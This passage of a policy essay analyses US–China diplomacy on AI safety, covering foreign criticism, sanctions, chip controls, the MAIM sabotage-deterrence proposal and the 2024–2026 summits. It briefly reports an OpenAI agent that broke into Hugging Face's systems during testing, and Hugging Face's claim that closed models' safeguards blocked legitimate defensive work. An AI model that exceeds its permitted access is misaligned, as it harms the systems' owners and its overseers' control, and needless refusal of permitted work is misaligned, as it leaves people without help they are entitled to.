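Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, found that the Chinese Communist Party often publicises foreign criticism, although Keck and Sikkink's argument suggests that censors should hide it because it might encourage people to complain. He collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, and the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had reported 228 of them.

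The newspaper was selective about which foreign criticism it printed. American criticism was more than twice as likely to appear as criticism from other Western sources, and non-Western criticism hardly ever appeared. In the four weeks after a clash between China and the United States, the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times. It almost never printed criticism that revealed a specific abuse. When Turkish ministers described the 2009 crackdown in Xinjiang as genocide, Chinese state media ignored them and attacked French and American news coverage.

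Gruffydd-Jones thinks the Party prints American criticism because such criticism makes people defend their country. To test this, he surveyed 1,200 people in China online in February 2016. One randomly chosen group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. Another group read the same words attributed to an African Union spokeswoman, and a third read nothing.

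The American version made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to complain that women's rights were not good enough and about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union version had no effect on complaints. Later in the survey, people in the American group read that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people, and the backlash disappeared.

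In *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China*, he found a similar reaction to a real event. In July 2011, President Obama met the Dalai Lama at very short notice, while interviewers for the Asian Barometer were halfway through a national survey. They spoke to 1,525 people in the five days before and the five days after the news broke, and the main analysis uses 1,212 of these interviews. On a ten-point scale of how democratic China is, the average answer rose from 6.63 to 7.20. Among people with above-average national pride, the share who considered China democratic rose by 11.6 percentage points.

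The Dalai Lama result is less certain than the experiment. A deadly attack in the Xinjiang city of Hotan the day after the news broke may have affected some answers. People may also have given interviewers safer answers while the newspapers were denouncing America, and the list experiment on support for the Party shows how much caution can distort a Chinese survey. Any effect probably faded as people turned to other news. The result did not entirely suit the Party, because the share of people who said democracy was always the best system also rose, from 81.3 to 88.7 per cent.

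This kind of backlash matters because public opinion sometimes affects policy. Gruffydd-Jones (2022), in *Hostile Forces*, credits years of campaigning by Chinese women's groups for a 2015 law against domestic violence. Public anger over wrongful executions also helped produce limits on the death penalty. He quotes the China scholar Andrew Nathan, who wrote in 1994 that foreign pressure had worked only when "it pushed in the same direction as internal forces". The new evidence suggests that foreign pressure can also weaken those internal forces.

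Propaganda can backfire on the Party too. *U.S. Rights Abuses Strengthen Support for Minority Rights in China*, published by PoliSciData, summarises two later experiments by Gruffydd-Jones in which Chinese people read state publicity about American racism. The publicity won the government some support, but also made readers more favourable to minority rights and more critical of China's own record.

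Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI, but American warnings about Chinese AI have the features that provoked a backlash. They come from China's main rival, often at tense moments, and many who give them say openly that they want China to stay behind. Gruffydd-Jones recommends that neutral countries lead the criticism and direct it at specific abuses and individual leaders. For AI, researchers from Singapore might publish the results of a safety test that a named Chinese model failed. His experiment only modestly supports this advice, since the African Union's criticism avoided a backlash but persuaded nobody.

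### What Beijing will do for its reputation

Kenneth Roth, who ran Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, thinks foreign criticism affects the Chinese government. ChinaFile's *China's Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, an excerpt from his book, argues that a government without elections needs foreign approval to persuade its people that its rule is legitimate.

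Beijing works hard to prevent criticism. It largely stopped buying Norwegian salmon after a private committee in Oslo gave the dissident Liu Xiaobo the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, and it raised tariffs on Australian exports when Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Human rights groups responded by getting governments to jointly condemn the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so that Beijing couldn't easily punish them all. The first joint statement, in July 2019, had 25 signatories, and one in October 2022 had 50.

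That same month, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against discussing Xinjiang. Xi Jinping reportedly telephoned several heads of state to ask them to support China.

It is harder to show that the criticism changed what happened in Xinjiang. Beijing at first denied the detention centres existed, then called them vocational training centres, and in 2019 announced that the trainees had graduated. Some detainees did go home, but others went to prison or into forced labour. Roth sees these shifts as a sign that pressure works. They fit the middle of the spiral, where a government concedes enough to quieten its critics but may go no further.

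Roth and Gruffydd-Jones study different audiences. Criticism from Washington can help the Party at home, even though a hostile vote at the United Nations embarrasses it abroad. The foreign audience may matter more for AI, because Beijing wants developing countries to see it as a generous partner. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. China would find it harder to dismiss a request for safety limits from those governments than one from a White House that is trying to restrict its access to chips.

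One precedent involving weapons is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996, two months after its last nuclear test. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the ban threatened to leave China permanently behind. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Social States* (2008) that China signed partly because it didn't want to be blamed for blocking a treaty that most countries supported. China had also just finished testing a new generation of smaller warheads, and neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty. Even so, the case suggests that Beijing can accept a freeze while behind if a large majority of countries want one and Washington signs too.

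### How sanctions work against autocracies

Sanctions are meant to hurt a government enough that it gives up a policy. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 attempts and judged about a third at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the goal was modest, such as freeing a prisoner. Robert Pape of the University of Chicago re-examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. But sometimes the threat of sanctions is enough, and lists of sanctions miss many of those cases.

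Autocracies are harder to influence from abroad than democracies, because a dictator who depends on a few powerful supporters can protect them and let everyone else suffer. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) found that sanctions tend to destabilise dictators who rule through personal patronage, but not governments run by a dominant party. Personal rulers often depend on foreign aid or export income, which outsiders can cut off. Party governments can usually raise taxes and direct money to the supporters and police they need. Xi has gathered a lot of personal power, but China still has an enormous tax base.

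Rivals are also unusually likely to resist pressure. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that countries expecting future conflict hesitate to give in, because a concession today may weaken them in the next dispute. This applies strongly to AI, which both the United States and China regard as a source of military power.

In 1993 President Clinton tried to coerce China economically by making its normal trading terms depend on progress on human rights. Beijing offered little, American companies feared losing business, and Clinton dropped the condition the next year. The Chinese government only had to wait for domestic political pressure in the United States to end the policy.

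Iran is a more encouraging case. Oil and banking sanctions roughly halved its oil exports between 2011 and 2013, and in 2015 it accepted inspections and strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief. The demand was specific, Iran knew how to end the sanctions, and most of its oil customers took part in them. Iran also held elections, though restricted ones, and in 2013 voters chose a president who had promised to seek relief.

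An equally broad campaign against China would be far more expensive. Since 2021, American law has presumed that any import from Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer can prove otherwise. Roth reports that Xinjiang's exports to the United States fell sharply, while its exports to the European Union rose by a third in 2022. China can also retaliate more effectively than Iran could. When China restricted rare earth exports in October 2025, the United States agreed to a truce under which it suspended one of its new technology controls for a year.

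### Chips as denial and as a bargaining chip

A sanction can coerce a country into changing its policy or deny it something useful. The American chip controls mainly do the latter. In October 2022 Washington barred sales to China of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips and of many machines for making advanced chips, and it has since changed the rules several times. The 2022 rules did not offer to lift the ban if China adopted certain safety standards or stopped a particular military programme, so Beijing could not end them by making a concession.

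Supporters of export controls on chips want to keep China short of computing power, and so far it has much less than the United States. China's refusal to change course therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. Using them to change Chinese policy would require Washington to state what it wanted and to be willing to sell the chips in return.

Chinese state media say the export controls do the opposite of what Washington wants. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. As Anthropic points out, the controls didn't create the ambition to be self-sufficient, but they gave Huawei many Chinese customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

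Easing export controls may not reverse China's shift away from American chips. In 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a weakened chip, in China, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Either the controls had led Beijing to decide against relying on American suppliers, or it had never intended to rely on them for long. In both cases, access to American chips becomes a weaker incentive as Chinese alternatives improve.

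Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, lists easing export controls among the issues "China truly cares about" in AI talks. If so, Washington still has something to trade, but it hasn't always used chips as a bargaining tool. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was discussing AI guardrails with the Chinese, said he knew nothing about the approvals, so he can hardly have been using them to win concessions on safety.

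Bessent argued at the summit that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, and he doubted there would be talks if China were. If he is right, chip controls help diplomacy by preserving America's lead, as Anthropic also argues.

The timing only partly supports Bessent's claim. America had been ahead for years, so the lead alone can't explain why these talks began in 2026. Lawder notes a more recent cause, the serious weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed in widely used software. Both governments had reason to fear that criminals would obtain such a model. Bessent could answer that Beijing was especially worried because the model was American. Chinese commentators said instead that Washington wanted the next AI talks because China was catching up, and each side would like its own public to believe that the other asked for them.

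America's lead in AI may have persuaded Beijing to negotiate, but it also gave Washington a reason to offer less. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Threatening to sabotage data centres

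*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterring China from building superintelligence in the way nuclear powers deter an attack, an approach it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Rivals afraid of being dominated or destroyed would try to stop a superintelligence project before it finished. They could start by spying, then covertly sabotage training runs, attack power supplies and computer networks, and finally bomb the data centres. If governments expect this, none of them should try to win outright. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this situation already exists, because data centres are easy to damage. They want governments to state their red lines, agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres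 far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

An American president who accepted the logic of threatening to sabotage a Chinese AI project would also have to accept that China might sabotage an American one. Advocates of restraint see this as part of the logic's appeal, because fear of Chinese sabotage could slow American companies even if Congress did nothing.

The main objection to the proposal is that neither government would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. The decisive advance might even be a better method that needs no additional chips. A government could wait until its threat was useless, or attack a nuclear power over a false alarm. Analysts at RAND raised this problem soon after the proposal appeared, and warned that a policy of preventive attack could make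 a crisis more dangerous.

The damage from sabotage might not last. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI developer that kept copies of its models elsewhere could recover similarly.

So far, no Chinese decision is known to have changed because of the threat of sabotage. The threat would be clearer if it were used to enforce an agreed limit. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, both governments would know which training runs were forbidden, though they would still need to detect any that took place.

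### Scientists who meet their rivals

The best-known unofficial contacts between rival powers are the Pugwash conferences, which have brought scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. At a 1964 meeting in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Most of the Soviet participants disagreed, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also disagreed when American leaders made the same case to him in 1967. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

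In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista draws on Soviet records and interviews to argue that repeated meetings persuaded influential Soviet scientists of such ideas, and that these scientists then persuaded officials. But Moscow also had reason to sign because its own missile defence worked poorly and the United States was preparing to build a better one.

The evidence from the 1980s is clearer. Soviet governments had long resisted letting foreigners monitor their nuclear tests from Soviet soil. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and within months American scientists were running earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged the project on the Soviet side. It showed that Moscow would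 accept monitors, at a time when the Reagan administration opposed a test ban.

Velikhov's access was essential. Sikkink cites Risse's conclusion that foreign groups can change a country's decisions only after they gain access to its political system and help form a winning coalition there. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan might play a role like Velikhov's in China, if Xi wanted to listen.

Chinese scientists have already helped enforce one international taboo. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. More than a hundred Chinese scientists publicly condemned him within about a day, and so did researchers at an international summit in Hong Kong that week. The government suspended his work, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

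The foreign and Chinese outcries came at the same time, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. It was also an easy case, because he had broken existing Chinese guidelines, embarrassed the government and given it nothing of military value. A company close to building superintelligence would have much more powerful supporters in the Chinese government. International contacts hadn't prevented the experiment either, even though several American scientists had known of his plans.

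The nearest equivalent to Pugwash for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing the following March, leading researchers from China and the West, including Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on several red lines. For example, they said that no AI system should help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

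These meetings show that prominent Chinese scientists will publicly endorse limits on AI. No one has shown that the meetings changed what Chinese or American companies build. Anthropic's reliance on Claude to write its code has since brought the company much closer to the scientists' limit on self-improvement than any developer was when they set it.

In 2019 Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began talks with a more military focus. Former officials and officers from both countries discussed how to keep AI weapons from starting a war by accident, including which targets should be off limits. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with that idea, but the American government had been asking for the commitment directly. The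 United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and China gave up little by joining them. Historians needed Soviet records and the memories of retired officials to show what Pugwash had achieved, and there is no such evidence yet from inside the Chinese government.

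## What Beijing wants from AI and what it has agreed to

Outsiders can't read the Politburo's files, so they have to infer Beijing's aims from its plans, its spending, the rules it imposes on its own companies and its promises to other governments. Some of this evidence conflicts.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China's main AI policy is about using the technology. The State Council's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI in research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. It aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no target for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. A government that followed the plan would judge progress by how widely AI is used, and might be content with models a few months behind the best.

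Other documents are more ambitious. A 2017 plan set a goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo stressed the importance of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as chatbots. Translating it as AGI can make Beijing sound as if it has entered a race. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, and listed chips first.

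The companies state their goals much more plainly. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, have recently discussed AGI in public, emphasising safety evaluation. Xiao, who works at a security research centre at Tsinghua University, also writes that Silicon Valley was shocked by how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, came to the best American models.

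Chinese spending on AI doesn't look like an all-out race. The Next Web puts the AI infrastructure commitments of five American companies at more than $650 billion for 2026, or about $130 billion each. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, although it later said it would spend more. The government set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in early 2025. Both funds are large, but the chip fund can't all be counted as AI spending because chips also go into cars, phones and missiles.

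Low spending could simply mean that Chinese companies can't get the chips they want, so a better test is what China does when it is allowed to buy more. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they could legally buy, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent isn't a neutral witness, but his account fits Beijing's earlier discouragement of orders for the weaker H20. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything by 2028 would be very unlikely to pass up those chips.

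A government that expected the contest to last into the 2030s might well do so, because it would care more about independence from American suppliers than about a year or two of speed. The evidence is therefore reason to doubt that China is sprinting for superintelligence, but not that it wants to have it eventually. It also gives little indication of what Xi would do if he became convinced that superintelligence was close.

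However, the objection to American restraint applies even if China isn't racing to build AGI. If the leader stops, a follower overtakes it just by carrying on, and Liang wants AGI whether or not the Politburo does. So the question is whether Beijing would stop its own companies. It certainly can, as it showed in July 2021 when it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and wiped out most of a huge industry within months. But the government saw tutoring as a burden on families, whereas it sees AI as a source of growth and power.

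### What China's own rules cover

In practice, a Chinese company needs approval from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before it offers a chatbot to the public. The agency had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. American campaigners are still asking Congress to require approval before release, though their reasons differ from Beijing's.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks that Chinese companies have to test for, in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. Each company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought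 to answer include some on China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics. The 31 risks do not include loss of control, and none specifically concerns biological weapons.

Other binding rules have similar aims. Since September 2025, for example, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and video. These rules protect the Party's control of information and, to some extent, consumers, but they do little about AI systems that deceive their developers.

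Chinese policy addresses catastrophic AI risk mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI could escape human control or spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, does require the state to strengthen its monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it doesn't specify which risks to assess.

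China already has most of the regulatory system it would need to control dangerous AI. The regulator makes companies test their models and can keep a service off the market. It could probably add tests for hacking or weapons knowledge through a new standard, without waiting for the broad AI law that the State Council has put off. The larger gap is the exemption for research and internal use. A company could run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory, perhaps to design the next one, without registering it. The SAFE AI Act before Congress is meant to close the same gap in the United States.

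### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in the state-run China Daily that both sides called the meeting constructive. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China's foreign ministry said that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

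The choice of negotiators helps to explain the difference. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China treated them more like the two countries' climate talks, as one of several supports for the whole relationship.

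Talks between the United States and China can break down over unrelated disputes. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island. The AI talks lapsed without such a dispute, and Xiao points out that the two governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

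Biden and Xi made the period's one specific promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's account of the meeting matched the American one on nuclear weapons, so neither government could later deny having agreed. The pledge included no means of verification, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, notes that little further cooperation followed before 2026.

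### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The first Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), dated 14 May, covers trade, Taiwan, Ukraine, health, tourism and law enforcement but doesn't mention AI. Five days later a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed what Bessent had already told reporters. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the spokesman said the leaders had had constructive exchanges about AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it.

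The agenda remained vague. American media reported that the topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government. The Wire China noted that neither government officially confirmed them. All three would be sensible places to start, and the first is close to loss of control.

Washington presented the summit as a set of business deals and titled its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (White House, 2026). Beijing presented it as agreement on a doctrine called "constructive strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two accounts and described the result as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity helps keep the peace between two leaders, but it is a poor basis for limiting AI because an inspector has to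 know what both sides mean.

Fudan University researchers noted reports that trade negotiators would now coordinate the AI talks on both sides, since they met often and had a working relationship. The researchers expected the dialogue to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. The arrangement makes a bargain easier, because the same officials can offer chips and ask for safety rules. It also means that the negotiators may know more about tariffs than about how AI systems fail. Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the dangers best but officials have the power to act on them.

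### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington that September. Days before the summit, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held an AI dialogue. It was the first of Trump's presidency and came two years after the Geneva talks.

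In public, Trump did not seem to want any such thing. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Two days later, hours before the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed with him, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice).

Xi gave no sign of agreeing. He said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read this as "some openness to setting boundaries" and contrasted it with Trump's long-standing opposition to guardrails.

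Trump claimed that China shared his opposition to new rules, but China's account of the private talks makes him sound much more like Xi. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that Trump thinks AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The White House hadn't published its own account by the next morning.

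The White House listed the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September, with AI seventh of the eight items. The AI passages in the two versions match almost word for word, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

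| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

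Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text did not use the new term. Researchers already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, while the White House now uses nearly the same word for all AI. If the two governments ever negotiate a ban on superintelligence, they will first have to agree on which systems it would cover.

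### What the incident channel could do

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Xiao gives the best reason for a hotline between rival countries. Suppose an AI system in one country malfunctions and attacks a computer network in the other. The victim would see a cyberattack from its main rival and might have very little time to decide whether to retaliate. The first country could prevent a war by quickly explaining that the attack was an accident and how to stop it, if the victim believed the explanation.

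A similar incident has already happened between friendlier parties. During testing, an OpenAI agent got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had stopped his team from using them to defend itself, so it turned to an open Chinese model, which Xiao says was developed by Z.ai. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the American government would have had to explain itself quickly to people with no reason to trust it.

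A communication channel helps only if both governments use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may also prefer to hide an AI accident, because reporting it could reveal how advanced a secret system was. Xiao therefore suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and moving to more formal arrangements as trust grows.

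The channel would not slow AI development, but it could indirectly help the two governments reach a later agreement. If they reported accidents honestly for a few years, each would learn whether it could trust the other's reports, and both would collect evidence about how AI systems go wrong. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts saw no major breakthroughs at the summit but thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

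### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen. Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and repeated his phrase about human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account also reports that Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation, which the English account omits. Neither account mentions the AI dialogue or the incident channel by name, although the next exchange was due that month.

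Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But he warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) again contrasted the two leaders' positions.

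Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC a day later that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In May, the Chinese foreign ministry had at least confirmed Bessent's report of a dialogue.

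Bessent's wording is also loose. He first referred to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own targets during a battle might violate the first version but comply with the last, because a general would have ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

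China's record elsewhere is another reason for caution. At an international summit on military AI in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a set of principles, but China did not. Neither China nor the United States signed the next version in February 2026. Both governments avoid making detailed promises in public. They may have made one in private, but it's hard to rely on a promise that only one of them has mentioned.

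Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In September Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. American officials might reply that if they held off whenever a meeting was near, Beijing could delay restrictions indefinitely by scheduling more meetings.

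### Is Beijing the obstacle?

At the White House in September 2026, the Chinese president urged AI safeguards and the American president resisted them. Domestic advocates usually have to explain why anyone should slow down when China won't, but at that point the more obvious resistance to a joint agreement came from the US government, which American citizens can vote out.

This complicates the argument of anyone who cites Beijing as the reason to do nothing, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit. Xi called for control, communication and the prevention of misuse. None of the official texts from 2024 to 2026 contains a Chinese offer to cap training runs, delay a model or admit inspectors. Grace thought China was well placed to propose that both countries slow down, but Xi didn't do so in 2026 despite several good opportunities.

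Beijing has been vague even about the talks it says it wants. Xiao, who favours cooperation and works at one of China's leading universities, writes that China has yet to state a clear agenda publicly, which leaves Washington to propose most of the items. The one specific mechanism in the September texts, the incident channel, followed an American proposal. Roytburg concludes that the Trump administration's public posture and its private diplomacy "don't fully line up". Trump's officials have been more cooperative than his posts suggest. Xi's speeches may overstate how cooperative China's officials have been.

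A sceptic would say that Xi loses nothing by praising rules that slow frontier AI development, because they mainly hurt the country in the lead. Safety talks also give Beijing a respectable setting in which to ask for chips. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, and according to China's account, Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". CSIS, another American think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, after the May summit, that Beijing was trying to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls.

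Even Xi's commitment to human control may mean less than it seems to. An American researcher probably thinks of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, but a Chinese official may also think of the Party's control over what chatbots say, which its rules already enforce. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" has often meant free from dependence on foreign suppliers. Xi could keep his word in the last two senses without doing anything about superintelligence.

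The sceptical reading is strong, but it doesn't explain why Xi has said similar things to Chinese audiences. He devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to AI safety, and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese officials use the leader's phrases to justify their own proposals, so a regulator who wants to test models for dangerous abilities can now quote Xi. Beijing also has a selfish reason to fear AI that escapes control, because the party is determined to stay in power and such AI could become a rival it couldn't suppress.

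China could settle some of the doubt without giving up much. It could add loss of control and weapons knowledge to the tests that its companies already have to run, or publish what it wants from the dialogue. Neither step would require it to trust Washington. Until it takes one, American advocates can fairly say that Beijing hasn't refused a limit on frontier AI, since there is no public record of anyone offering it one, but not that it would agree to one.

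Caution about both governments seems right for now. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in competing with each other makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### The wider forums on offer

China has taken part in the international AI safety talks from the start. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 it signed a broader statement at a summit in Paris that the United States and Britain declined to sign. Neither statement limits what a developer may build, so signing them shows that China is willing to take part but is little evidence of what it would give up.

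China is now building its own international AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg counts 29 countries in it, none of them a major Western democracy, while Asia Times reports 28 partner countries. China presents the body to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

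Many of those countries have different worries from the American safety movement. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Such a government would see a treaty that let two powers control all the advanced chips as that kind of denial. Beijing would find it hard to dismiss these countries if they asked for safety limits, but so far the organisation has mainly dealt with access to the technology.

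Xiao reports that some American policymakers see the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure the supply of chips and other AI materials. Two rival groups could each write safety rules for their own members, but those rules would do little about a race between the groups.

Britain is trying to reach an agreement on AI through the G20, which includes both. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

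The United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all belong to the G20, so a compact there would reach several governments that domestic campaigners can't. Xi has already used Burnham's central phrase, and the plan for sharing incidents resembles the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump has rejected any global mechanism to control AI. The independent checks would be the hardest part for Beijing as well, because they would let outsiders examine Chinese models instead of taking Beijing's word. If British campaigners want the compact to do more than repeat what Xi and Trump have already said, those checks are the part to press Burnham on.

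## Whether rivals have answered restraint with restraint

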